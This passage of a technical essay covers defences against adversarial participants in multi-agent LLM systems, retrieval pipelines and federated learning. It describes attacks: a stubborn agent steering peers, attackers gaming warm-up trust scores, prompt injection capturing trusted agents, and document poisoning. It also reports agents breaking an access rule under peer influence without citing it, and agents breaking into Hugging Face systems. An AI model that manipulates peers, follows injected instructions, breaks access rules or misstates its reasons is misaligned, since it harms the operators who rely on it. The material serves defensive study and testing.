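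The operator can compare the team's answer with the correct one on a benchmark, but not in real use, where nobody knows the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using a human or a language model as the judge, and their results depend heavily on which model is used. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned shares for only two agents when the team had five.

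Even the stronger judge often rewarded code that didn't work on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, although it had a reference solution and test functions. A single Llama agent solved 32% of a sample before talking to the others and 16% afterwards. The team with credibility scores solved 16% when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random, so the scores didn't recover any of the lost accuracy. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might then make more sense to give the task to the judge directly.

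The claim to tolerate a majority of adversaries also depends entirely on the judge. If three agents agree on one answer and two on another, the answers alone can't show which group is adversarial. The judge needs information beyond the agents' agreement, so it has the same role as the pre-trusted peers in EigenTrust.

The operator can also mix in test questions whose answers it already knows, as Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) do in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. This gives a reliable reward, but only for the test questions. An attacker who cares about a single decision can answer all the test questions honestly and lie only on that decision.

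### A judge that reads what the attacker wrote

A language model that judges a discussion reads text that the attacker wrote and may respond to its tone as well as its content, whereas tone has no effect on a server's calculation of the distance between two updates. An attacker could sound more certain than is justified, or take credit for another agent's idea.

Abedini and colleagues have indirect evidence that tone matters. In their experiments, one attacker defended a wrong answer against several honest agents. Instructing the honest agents to write more persuasively, with the same models and questions, clearly lowered the attacker's success with three of the models. The readers were other agents, so the experiment doesn't test how a judge would react, but a judge built on a similar model would probably react similarly.

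*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Menczer, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which one language model tried to make another's beliefs more extreme. The persuading model succeeded both by reinforcing a belief the target already held and by promoting one the target had considered unimportant, but reinforcement had the stronger effect. The targets played human characters with opinions, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. If it does, an attacker in a debate would do best to support a mistake that some honest agent is already inclined to make.

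It is also hard to tell from a log who influenced whom. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa reports an experiment by the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. The agent could read messages from ten teammates, all of which the researchers had scripted.

| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
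| --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 33% |
| Argued for breaking it | 9% to 17% |
| None reversed their position (separate series) | 44% |
| Eight reversed their position | 98% |

Teammates who argued for a violation made the agent less likely to commit one, but when teammates changed their minds, the agent almost always followed. In more than 400 violations, it never gave a teammate as its reason. A judge that assigned contributions from such a log would probably blame the teammates that argued and overlook those that set the example. The experiment used one model in a scenario that the researchers had tuned to leave it undecided, so the percentages don't apply generally. Logs can also contain clearer evidence of peer influence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, one of them wrote that its "peers" were "doing it".

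### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agreement is good evidence only if the agents' errors are independent. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If every copy gives the same wrong answer to 15% of questions, adding copies cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 85%.

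Credibility scores based on agreement can penalise a correct agent when most of the other agents run the same model. Suppose four agents run one model and a fifth runs another. Whenever the four share a mistake and the fifth is right, the fifth loses credibility for disagreeing. An attacker who knows which questions mislead the common model doesn't need to control any agents on those questions.

Discussion can make a shared bias worse. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how four models distort a belief as it passes from one agent to another. The two GPT models exaggerated in both directions, Llama shifted everything down, and Claude amplified the negative side. When agents readily gave up their initial views, the lopsided distortions built up over successive rounds until the group was confident in a wrong answer (the correct value was 0.50),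 even though nobody was attacking. When each agent stayed partly attached to its initial view, the error remained small.

### One agent that never changes its mind

That remedy comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. Abedini and colleagues use the same model to predict when a single attacker can steer a network of agents. In each round, agent $i$ updates its belief $b_i$ like this:

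$$b_i' = \gamma\, s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s initial belief, $\gamma$ is the pull of that belief (the agent's stubbornness), and $\alpha$ is how far the agent sticks to its current belief. It gives agent $j$ the weight $w_{ij}$, and its weights sum to 1.

If the honest agents have no stubbornness ($\gamma = 0$) and the attacker never moves, everyone ends up with the attacker's belief. A low weight only delays this. Suppose every honest agent replaces its belief each round with a weighted average of the group's beliefs, and the attacker has 20% of the weight. After ten rounds, the honest agents have moved 89% of the way to the attacker's position. If the attacker has 5% of the weight, they have moved 40% of the way.

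With some stubbornness, they settle in between. What matters is the peer pull $\psi$, the part of an agent's final belief that comes from others:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

Suppose there are six agents, one of them an attacker, and $\psi = 0.8$. The table shows how much of the group's final average belief comes from the attacker, depending on its position and the weight its neighbours give it.

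| Attacker's position | With 20% of the weight | With 60% of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub, connected to all the others, who only talk to it | 83% | 83% |
| Fully connected group | 54% | 75% |
| Leaf, connected only to the hub | 40% | 62% |

Credibility weights make no difference when the attacker is the hub, the only agent the others hear from, because it gets all the weight they give to peers, whatever its score. Many systems have such a hub, an agent that hands out tasks and collects the results.

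The experimental results match this ranking. Abedini and colleagues tested groups of six agents on multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools, using six language models. The attacker defended a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. The researchers counted how many honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker. The attack succeeded in 65% of cases when the attacker was at the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when the attacker was at a leaf.

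They also fitted the formula to the agents' stated beliefs. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and task, and 77% to 97% when they fitted it to the first rounds and used it to predict the last three. The formula describes the agents' behaviour rather than a calculation they performed, and it was least accurate for the smallest model.

In idw's press release about the work, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network in which one provider sets up its agent to steer decisions in the provider's favour. The agent keeps arguing through the normal channels, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

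Making honest agents more stubborn would help them resist the attacker, but they would also ignore good arguments, and the group might never agree. Adding honest agents also helps, but it helps least when the attacker is the hub.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, experimented with populations of language-model agents that had settled on a shared convention. A committed minority can move such a population to a new convention by way of an intermediate one, and may need fewer agents for this than for a direct challenge. A safety limit based on the number of attackers needed to overturn the current convention directly may therefore be too high.

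### Trust earned in a warm-up

The formula suggests lowering the attacker's weight, so Abedini and colleagues built a system that does. A central operator measures how often each agent's first answer is right, before the others can influence it. The operator then adds a trust score to each message that the agent sends, and tells the recipients to follow the answer with the most trust behind it. They tested three versions:

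- **Warm-up.** The agents first answer ten test questions. An agent's trust is its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64, and it never changes after that.
- **Sparse.** All agents start at 0.5, and the operator updates their trust after a random 20% of the questions.
- **Warm-up and sparse.** The operator does both.

The adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

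| Model | Ordinary attacker, no defence | Ordinary attacker, warm-up | Adaptive attacker, warm-up | Adaptive attacker, warm-up and sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

This is the clearest experimental evidence that a weighting scheme can be worse than none. GPT-OSS resisted the attacker well on its own, but with frozen trust scores the attack almost always worked. Even with later updates, the attacker did better against three of the five models than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, because the attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up. That seems fair, although an attacker who doesn't know can behave well for longer.

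The size of the effect is hard to explain by arithmetic. In a fully connected group of six, an honest agent reads messages from four honest peers and one attacker. If the attacker's trust is 1.0 and each honest peer's is 0.64, the honest peers have a combined trust of 2.56 and should win easily. Yet the attack succeeded 95% of the time on average across the three network layouts, which means at least 85% in each. The agents were told to add up the trust behind each answer, but they often seem to have followed whoever had the highest score. The model interprets a weight in a prompt as text, so limiting an agent's share of the total weight may not limit its influence.

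Suppose a program counts the votes instead. Fault-tolerant consensus protocols, which ensure that all honest computers accept the same result, typically need faulty participants to hold less than a third of the votes. Suppose also that votes are weighted by trust score, and that a group has one attacker with a score of 1.0 and three honest agents with 0.64 each. The attacker then holds 34% of the vote, which is over the limit, although it is only one of four agents. Such protocols also guarantee only that the honest agents accept the same answer, which can still be wrong.

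### Honest agents that an attacker takes over

An attacker can avoid having to build a reputation by taking over an agent that is already trusted. Agents read web pages, emails and files, any of which can contain instructions that the agent then follows. The compromised agent keeps the same owner, identity and record.

Techno-Science's *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein* reports on a 16-day experiment with eight small virtual worlds of ten agents each. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, spread false information and exposed agents' private memories. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks. Some agents recognised dangerous content, warned their neighbours and then kept using it. In one case, agents stored a malicious address in memory, and one of them opened it about 46 hours later.

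A reputation system would have handled this badly. The agents that gave the warnings were right, so they would have gained credibility. A check just after the attack would have found nothing wrong, and two days later the harmful action would have come from an agent in good standing.

A captured agent keeps its good standing for longer when scores change slowly. If scores change by 2% per question, as in the example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the agent can give 34 bad answers before its score has halved. If the operator checks a random fifth of the questions, the first check comes on average at the fifth question after the takeover, and a single check only partly corrects the score. If the injected instructions apply to only one kind of question, the agent may pass most of the checks.

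### Sources of documents as participants

Many language models look up documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). This makes the websites and accounts that supply the documents participants, and anyone who can publish a page can contribute. An obvious defence is to trust some sources more than others. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance to the question by its source's reliability score. An attacker can make up for a low source score by writing a more relevant document, just as a client can make up for a bad reputation by declaring more data. But if relevance can't exceed 1, a document from a source scored 0.3 can never outrank a document with a relevance of 0.4 from a source scored 0.9.

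The scores still have to come from somewhere. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them by cross-checking the sources. Their method, RA-RAG, works like this:

1. A language model answers a set of fact-checking questions several times, each time using the documents of one source only. If the source has nothing relevant, it answers "I don't know".
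2. All $N$ sources start with a weight of 1, and a weighted vote decides the answer to each question.
3. A source's reliability $w_i$ is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer. Its new weight is $Nw_i - 1$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the weights stop changing.

When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source, selects the first four that have relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote among them.

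Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources. The honest ones gave correct information 90% of the time and the adversaries 10% of the time. These are the accuracies in per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with Llama 3 as the model:

| Adversaries out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | True reliabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
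| 1 | 61 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | 69 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 41 | 56 | 67 | 67 |
| 7 | 29 | 33 | 56 | 56 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities, even with seven adversaries. But the adversaries didn't coordinate. Each one independently picked one of nine wrong answers to each question, and seven votes spread that way often lose to two honest sources that agree.

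The outcome changes if the liars agree on one wrong answer. In the tests, every source had documents for 60% of the questions. Suppose the honest sources are always right when they have an answer, but the attackers plant a document for every fact-checking question. If each side wins half of the ties, the estimated weights develop as follows:

| Pass | Four colluders: attacker's weight | Four colluders: honest weight | Three colluders: attacker's weight | Three colluders: honest weight |
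| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | −1 | 8 |

If three of the nine sources collude, they lose all their influence, but four colluders take complete control despite being a minority, because fewer than four of the five honest sources answer most questions. The system then ranks the four colluders as the most reliable sources, so it never consults the honest ones on any question the colluders cover.

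In a test on real sources, Hwang and colleagues used news articles to check claims by two politicians and one social media account. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the true values of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. They note that the method works less well for specialised topics with few other sources, where colluders would also have the least competition. Because the system estimates reliability in advance, a trusted account that gets hacked keeps its weight until the next update.

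An attacker may need only one document. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack that plants a single document without access to the model's internals. The attack succeeded 78% of the time against one correct document and 63% of the time against five. The system passed only five documents to the model, so even against five correct documents, the planted one must have reached the top five in most cases. The model's answer then followed it over the other four, although it would have lost if every document had counted as one vote.

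*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) therefore checks the documents for contradictions before the model answers. It keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another, using their reliability ranking to help choose the set. In the paper's example, two of five documents are corrupt, and the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are equally large, so the ranking decides between them. This method would stop a lone document like the one in *MIRAGE* if several uncorrupted documents contradict it. It can't help when the planted documents agree with one another and outnumber the uncorrupted ones, because they then form the largest consistent set.

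*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) studies an attack that may succeed even against an honest majority. The attack splits one false claim across several documents that each look harmless alone, and the claim takes effect only when the model reads them together. If none of these documents contradicts an honest one, comparing documents in pairs gives no grounds for removing any of them. Retrieving more documents normally makes it easier to outvote a false claim, but here it also makes the model more likely to receive all the pieces.

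## Designing a weighting scheme that is not the weakest part

A weighting scheme should keep the attackers' share of the total weight below a stated bound, even under the best attack on the weighting itself. This standard doesn't depend on a list of attacks, which is useful because an operator can't foresee every way to capture a weight. Ideally, the bound is no higher than the attackers' share under equal weights. Otherwise the scheme can be worse than having none, as it was for GPT-OSS in experiments by Abedini and colleagues.

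It is almost impossible to design a weighting scheme that never gives attackers more than an equal share of the weight. If a scheme can ever give one participant more weight than another, attackers who fully control the evidence can make sure they get more. Only equal weights, or evidence that attackers can't influence, prevent this. A designer can still limit how far attackers' weight can rise above an equal share in the worst case, and get as much benefit as possible from unequal weights within that limit.

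### Caps, floors and exclusions

Suppose a scheme never lets the highest weight exceed $R$ times the lowest. With $b$ attackers and $h$ honest participants, the attackers' weight share $W$ then satisfies

$$\frac{W}{1-W} \le R\,\frac{b}{h}$$

Alternatively, the scheme can weight all participants equally but let the server exclude a limited number of them. The table compares the two approaches for ten participants, two of them attackers. In the worst case the attackers control all the evidence, and in the best case the server judges everyone correctly.

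| Rule | Attackers' share, worst case | Attackers' share, best case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% |
| Highest weight at most 2 times the lowest | 33% | 11% |
| Highest weight at most 4 times the lowest | 50% | 6% |
| Exclude at most one participant | 22% | 11% |
| Exclude at most two participants | 25% | 0% |

Excluding at most one participant has the same best case as letting weights vary by a factor of two, but a much milder worst case. If weights can vary by a factor of two, attackers can halve all eight honest weights relative to their own, whereas with one exclusion they can remove only one honest participant. This is a strong reason to let reputation exclude participants but never increase their weight.

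Excluding a client by mistake harms that client, and also harms the model if no other client holds the same kind of data, so exclusions should expire after a while. The server must also keep to its limit on exclusions when more participants look malicious than the limit allows it to exclude, even though this will feel wrong during an obvious attack.

A maximum weight without a minimum gives little protection. If no weight may exceed 1 but the weights of eight honest participants fall to 0.1 each, two attackers with weight 1 hold 2/2.8, or 71%, of the total. A cap on each participant's *share* of the total works without a minimum. If nobody may hold more than 15%, two attackers can't hold more than 30%, whatever happens to the honest scores. Truncating declared data sizes limits groups of clients in the same way. The drawback is that the cap also limits excellent contributors.

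Among language-model agents, a program has to enforce the limit by counting votes, since a score written into a prompt doesn't limit anything.

### Weights on top of a robust rule

A cap limits the weight attackers hold but not the values they send, so a weighted mean is still unsafe. If attackers hold a third of the weight, a trimmed mean that discards a third of the weight at each end returns a value within the range of the honest values.

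The server has to trim from each end the largest share of the total weight that attackers could capture. In the example with ten participants and weights that vary by a factor of two, that share is 33%, so the rule keeps only the middle third of the weight. With equal weights, it could trim 20% from each end and keep 60%. The extra trimming reduces accuracy even when no attacker captures any weight.

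The order of filtering and weighting also matters. The pipeline in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) first filters out inconsistent updates, then averages the rest, with an option to give less weight to borderline ones. If the filter ignores the weights, an attacker can't use a captured reputation to get a bad update past it. Attackers who get through can still benefit from the weights used in averaging, so those should vary only a little.

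Clipping, which limits the length of each gradient, is the simplest robust step. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but has no effect on others, or even makes them worse.

### Losing reputation faster than gaining it

An on-off attacker relies on the reputation it recovers between attacks, so losses should be larger than gains. The right ratio depends on how often the server wrongly suspects honest participants. The filter described earlier flags honest behaviour in 20% of rounds and attacks in 60%. Suppose reputation rises by 0.01 after a round without a flag and falls by some multiple of that after a flag.

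| Loss per flag, compared with gain | Honest client's average change over 100 rounds | Share of rounds an attacker can strike without losing reputation overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | +0.60 | 75% |
| 2 times | +0.40 | 33% |
| 3 times | +0.20 | 13% |
| 4 times | 0 | 0% |
| 5 times | −0.20 | – |

Tripling the penalty cuts the attacker's opportunities by a factor of six. Multiplying it by five makes honest clients lose reputation too, and eventually everyone looks malicious. In general, if the server wrongly flags a fraction $q$ of honest rounds, the penalty must stay below $(1-q)/q$ times the gain. A server with a better filter can therefore use harsher penalties.

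This doesn't help if an attacker gains more from a single attack than the lost reputation was worth. Reputation should depend on the stakes of each decision. Suppose a wrong answer from an AI agent costs \$1 on routine questions and \$1,000 on a payment. An agent that has answered 100 routine questions correctly has saved its owner at most \$100. If that record gives it full control of the payment, the attacker can gain far more than it invested in building the record. If the agent can raise the probability of a wrong payment by at most 10 percentage points, the expected damage is at most \$100, which is no more than the agent could have saved its owner before.

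### Evidence from separate sources, and audits at random

Combining several kinds of evidence adds little if one attacker controls them all. A client can manipulate both its update's distance from the others and its cosine similarity with them, because it chooses the update. An attacker would find it harder to pass both a test on the server's root dataset and a replay of the client's training.

If the server averages three scores, an attacker with two perfect scores and a zero still gets 0.67. Taking the lowest score instead gives the attacker zero, but it also penalises more honest participants. If each source wrongly flags an honest participant 10% of the time, independently of the others, 27% of honest participants will be flagged by at least one source. Requiring two of the three sources to flag a participant before excluding it reduces this to 2.8%, and an attacker who wants to frame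 someone has to corrupt two sources.

Thorough checks often take too much computation to run on every contribution, but the server can run them on a random sample. If it replays 5% of contributions, it adds about 5% to the total training work, and an attacker has about an even chance of getting through 14 attacks undetected. The server must choose the sample after participants have committed to their contributions, or attackers will behave well when they expect an audit. Random audits deter repeated attacks much better than single ones. A backdoor that takes one round to plant has a 95% chance of escaping, so the server should also audit more often when a successful attack would do more harm.

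### The influence limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) introduced a mechanism with a proven limit on total damage for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item. Attackers have an obvious motive to manipulate these ratings. Resnick and Sami's 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mentions a side market in which companies paid to get articles rated highly on the website Digg.

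The system tracks how much each rater has helped the predictions for one user:

1. Before a rating arrives, the system has a prediction for the item. The rating changes it.
2. If the user later rates the item, the system compares the errors of the predictions before and after that change. The difference is the rater's impact, which is positive if the rating helped.
3. Each rater has a credit, which starts at a small constant $c/n$ and changes by the impact of every rating.
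4. The system limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the worst possible damage is no larger than its credit.

The credit can therefore never fall below zero, so a rater's total damage can't exceed its total benefit by more than $c/n$. An attacker with $n$ identities can do at most $n \times c/n = c$ of net damage over all items. Resnick and Sami call this guarantee $(n,c)$-robustness, and it holds however few of the raters are honest.

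One way to enforce step 4 is to let a rater with a credit of 0.01 move the prediction only 1% of the way towards the value its rating suggests. Suppose the prediction is a 50% chance that the user likes the item, the rating suggests 90%, and error is the squared distance from the truth, with a maximum of 1. The prediction moves to 50.4%. If the user does like the item, the error falls from 0.2500 to 0.2460 and the rater's credit rises to 0.014. If the rater keeps being right about similar items, its credit passes 1 after 15 items, giving it full influence.

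Suppose the rater starts lying at that point. One lie that moves a prediction from 50% to 10% for an item the user likes adds 0.56 to the error and reduces the rater's credit from 1.06 to 0.50, so its next lie has only half the influence. However it continues, it can't do more than 1.06 of damage, and it has already done 1.05 of good. An on-off attacker can repeat this cycle forever without increasing its net damage. Copying the current prediction doesn't earn credit either, because it changes nothing.

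This protection disadvantages honest newcomers, because the system at first ignores most of what they know. The table continues the example with $c = 1$ and a newcomer who is always right.

| Identities the system must withstand ($n$) | Starting credit | Items until full influence | Error reduction lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 43 | 9.1 |

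Each hundredfold increase in the number of identities adds about the same amount to the information lost per honest rater. Resnick and Sami prove in general that this loss is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$, and that no $(n,c)$-robust system can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case, because a lucky random guesser looks like an informed rater until the system has seen many ratings. If attackers can create unlimited identities, a robust system has to ignore everyone, so the influence limiter still needs identities to be hard to create.

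A fixed limit on each rater's influence would also bound the damage, but the best raters could never have more influence than a newcomer. The influence limiter lets them earn more, and rating honestly is the best way to earn it.

The guarantee covers only immediate damage. Because the prediction algorithm also learns from the ratings, a false rating can mislead its later predictions for other items. Resnick and Sami leave this as an open problem. The mechanism also needs to learn the truth eventually, which a group of agents can do for forecasts and test questions. A federated learning server could measure each update's impact on its root dataset, but like Zeno it would miss a backdoor that no example there triggers. If some decisions matter more than others, the system has to multiply each error by the stakes of the decision. Otherwise attackers can build reputation on trivial items and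 use it to manipulate an important one.

### How many attackers to assume

Most robust aggregation rules require the operator to set the maximum number of attackers they should tolerate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when that number is wrong. The error can be arbitrarily large if the number is too low, and the rule discards information from honest participants if it is too high.

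A rule that tolerates attackers can introduce error even when nobody attacks. Suppose ten honest clients send updates, two of them 1 and the other eight 0. The right answer is the mean, 0.2. A rule that tolerates two attackers has to return 0, because the two clients that sent 1 might be attackers and the other eight all sent 0. The rule's squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance of the updates (0.16).

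No rule can avoid this. Let $n$ be the number of clients, $f$ the true number of attackers and $\hat f$ the number the rule tolerates, with $\hat f$ at least $f$. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the squared error is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

times the average squared spread of the honest updates. With $n = 10$, $f = 0$ and $\hat f = 2$, this is exactly the quarter in the example. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had already proved a result for the case without attackers in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*: the more attackers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none.

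Chen and colleagues also trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers assumed | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very uneven data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
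| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

With similar data, the operator should clearly err towards assuming too many attackers. Assuming seven attackers when there are four loses two points, while assuming three loses fifty. With very uneven data, assuming too many isn't safe either. Tolerating just two attackers who don't exist loses almost 13 points.

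With very uneven data and the rule set for four attackers, the model did better when four attackers were present (54.6%) than when there were none (48.5%), probably because the attackers' noise took up some of the extreme positions that the rule trims anyway. For each parameter, the rule drops eight of 16 honest values when there are no attackers, but only four of 12 when four attackers send extreme values. Attackers whose values stayed within the honest spread would not have had this effect.

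Sometimes the plain mean is the better choice even under attack. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied clients that have false labels but otherwise train as instructed. This limits how far their updates can be from the true gradient, and the mean multiplies that distance by the attackers' share of the weight. If honest clients differ from one another about as much as the mislabelled ones differ from them, dropping honest updates does more harm than including the bad ones. Peng and colleagues proved that the mean does better when clients' data differ enough, and confirmed it in experiments with 10% of clients poisoned. The result doesn't cover forged updates, which can be any distance from the true gradient.

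### Scores that the server isn't allowed to compute

Most of these rules need the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it's unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum can work with existing secure aggregation protocols, since these mainly compute sums. Researchers have tried several compromises.

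In *RFLPA* (2024), clients split their updates into secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing individually. The protocol uses the shares to compute each update's cosine similarity with the server's own update, so the server can weight updates as FLTrust does. The paper reports competitive accuracy with up to 30% attackers, and more than 75% less communication and computation than an earlier scheme. Secret sharing improves privacy, but attackers can presumably exploit the same sideways directions as when the cosine is visible.

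*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other approaches. PEAR computes similarity scores on encrypted updates. FedGT borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture. In a simple version, nine clients are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the server sees only the sum of the updates in each row and column. If one client is malicious, one row and one column look bad, and the malicious client is where they cross. If two are malicious, in different rows and columns, the bad rows and columns cross at four clients, two of them honest. Each client also has less privacy, because the server sees sums over three clients instead of nine.

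Younesi and colleagues have each client add noise to its update, and FLARE scores the noisy version. The noise hides the client's data, but it also hides part of the difference between honest and malicious updates. *Fast, Private, and Protected* judges whole rounds instead of individual updates, but it again relies on declarations, since clients test the combined model on their own data and report the loss. A malicious client could report a high loss after a good round to damage the reputations of everyone who took part.

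The simplest compromise is to give up scoring and weight all clients equally, while requiring each client to prove cryptographically that the norm of its update is within a set limit. Attackers' share of the total weight then equals their share of the clients, though the server cannot tell which clients they are.

Robust rules can weaken privacy. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a malicious client that sends manipulated updates to reconstruct other clients' training images. Defences meant to improve robustness or privacy sometimes raised the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% over the baseline. Krum could have this effect because it passes on a single client's update unmixed, so anyone who receives the new model can calculate that update by subtracting the old model.

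### A test procedure

Most published tests of reputation schemes don't attack the reputation itself. Rahmati and Rahmati, for example, tested four attacks with 30% malicious clients, and accuracy never fell below 94.3%. But the attackers never tried to earn or keep a good score. As the paper describes them, two of the four attacks, negating an update and flipping its signs, are also the same operation.

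A better test starts by giving the attackers the full rule, including its thresholds. This isn't overly pessimistic. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) presents an attacker that doesn't know the rule and learns from feedback, round by round, how to get its updates accepted. The attackers should then try at least the following:

| Attack on the weights | What the attackers do | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
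| Mimicry | Stay close to honest updates and add the largest shift that keeps a good score | Their weight share while the shift accumulates |
| On-off behaviour | Track their own reputation and strike when it pays most | Their share at each strike, and the time they need to recover |
| False evidence | Falsify data sizes, losses or ratings, or taint the reference data | The increase in share for each source they falsify |
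| Framing | Try to lower the score of chosen honest participants | The lowest honest weight, and whom the server excludes |
| New identities | Return under new names, or add accounts | Their total share over all accounts |

The attackers should also combine these, because each may use up a margin the designer left for another. They need to tune their attacks to the data as well. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that two older attacks, the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed mean of *Fall of Empires*, became much stronger when recalibrated for uneven data and often beat the newer Min-Max attack.

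Testers should report the attackers' highest share of the total weight as well as the model's accuracy, because accuracy doesn't reveal influence that attackers haven't used yet. They also need to run the same attacks against two baselines: equal weights with clipping, and a plain robust aggregation rule. Without these baselines, a scheme can get credit for protection that clipping alone would have provided.

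*PoCQ* (2026), which presents a reputation scheme for decentralised learning, gives its robust baselines, Krum and the trimmed mean, the true number of attackers and a view of every update. This is a hard but fair test of the new scheme, but no operator has that information. Running the baselines with a few wrong attacker counts as well would show what they achieve in practice.

### Repairing an invented scheme

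The following invented scheme combines features of several published ones. Forty clinics train a model to read X-rays, and eight of them are malicious. Each clinic starts with a reputation of 1.0. In every round, the server measures how similar each clinic's update is to the trimmed mean of all updates, and it updates the clinic's reputation as a running average of these similarities with $\gamma = 0.9$. A clinic's weight is its reputation times the number of X-rays it declares. Every clinic actually has 1,000. The 24 honest clinics with typical patients settle at a reputation of 0.85, and the eight honest clinics with unusual patients settle at 0.65.

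The redesign makes these changes:

1. The server ignores declared sizes. (If the clinics differed a lot in size, it could truncate them instead.)
2. Every clinic has weight 1 or 0. The server may exclude at most four at a time, and each exclusion expires after ten rounds.
3. Excluding a clinic takes two of three sources: its reputation, a test on the server's own X-rays, and an audit that replays the training of two random clinics per round.
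4. A bad verdict costs three times as much reputation as a good one earns.
5. The server accepts one account per licensed clinic. New accounts spend 20 rounds on probation, during which the server scores their updates without using them.
6. The server clips every update to the median length and applies a trimmed mean that tolerates eight attackers.

The table gives the attackers' weight share under the original scheme and the highest share they could reach under the new one. Equal weights would give them 20%.

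| Attack | Original scheme | Redesigned scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earn a reputation of 0.95, then strike | 23% | 22% |
| Also declare 3,000 X-rays each | 47% | 22% |
| Instead, copy a typical clinic until the unusual clinics' reputations fall to 0.3 | 25% | 22% |
| Combine all of the above | 50% | 22% |
| Return under new names after each strike | 24% | 0% during probation |
| Keep the old accounts and add eight more | 38% | 36% |

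Most of the original scheme's weakness comes from the declared sizes. Reputation alone gives the attackers only a few points more than equal weights would, since honest reputations can't fall far behind. In the redesign, the worst outcome of the first four attacks is that the server excludes four honest clinics, which leaves the attackers with 8/36 of the weight. Attackers can exceed this limit only by using extra accounts, so the guarantee depends on how reliable the licence check is.

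The redesign is worse against careless attackers. If all eight reverse their updates in every round, the original scheme cuts their reputations and weights to zero. In the new scheme the server can exclude only four of them, and the other four keep 4/36 (11%) of the total weight, so clipping and trimming have to limit their influence. The clinics must also let the server see individual updates or accept the overhead of a protocol like *RFLPA*.

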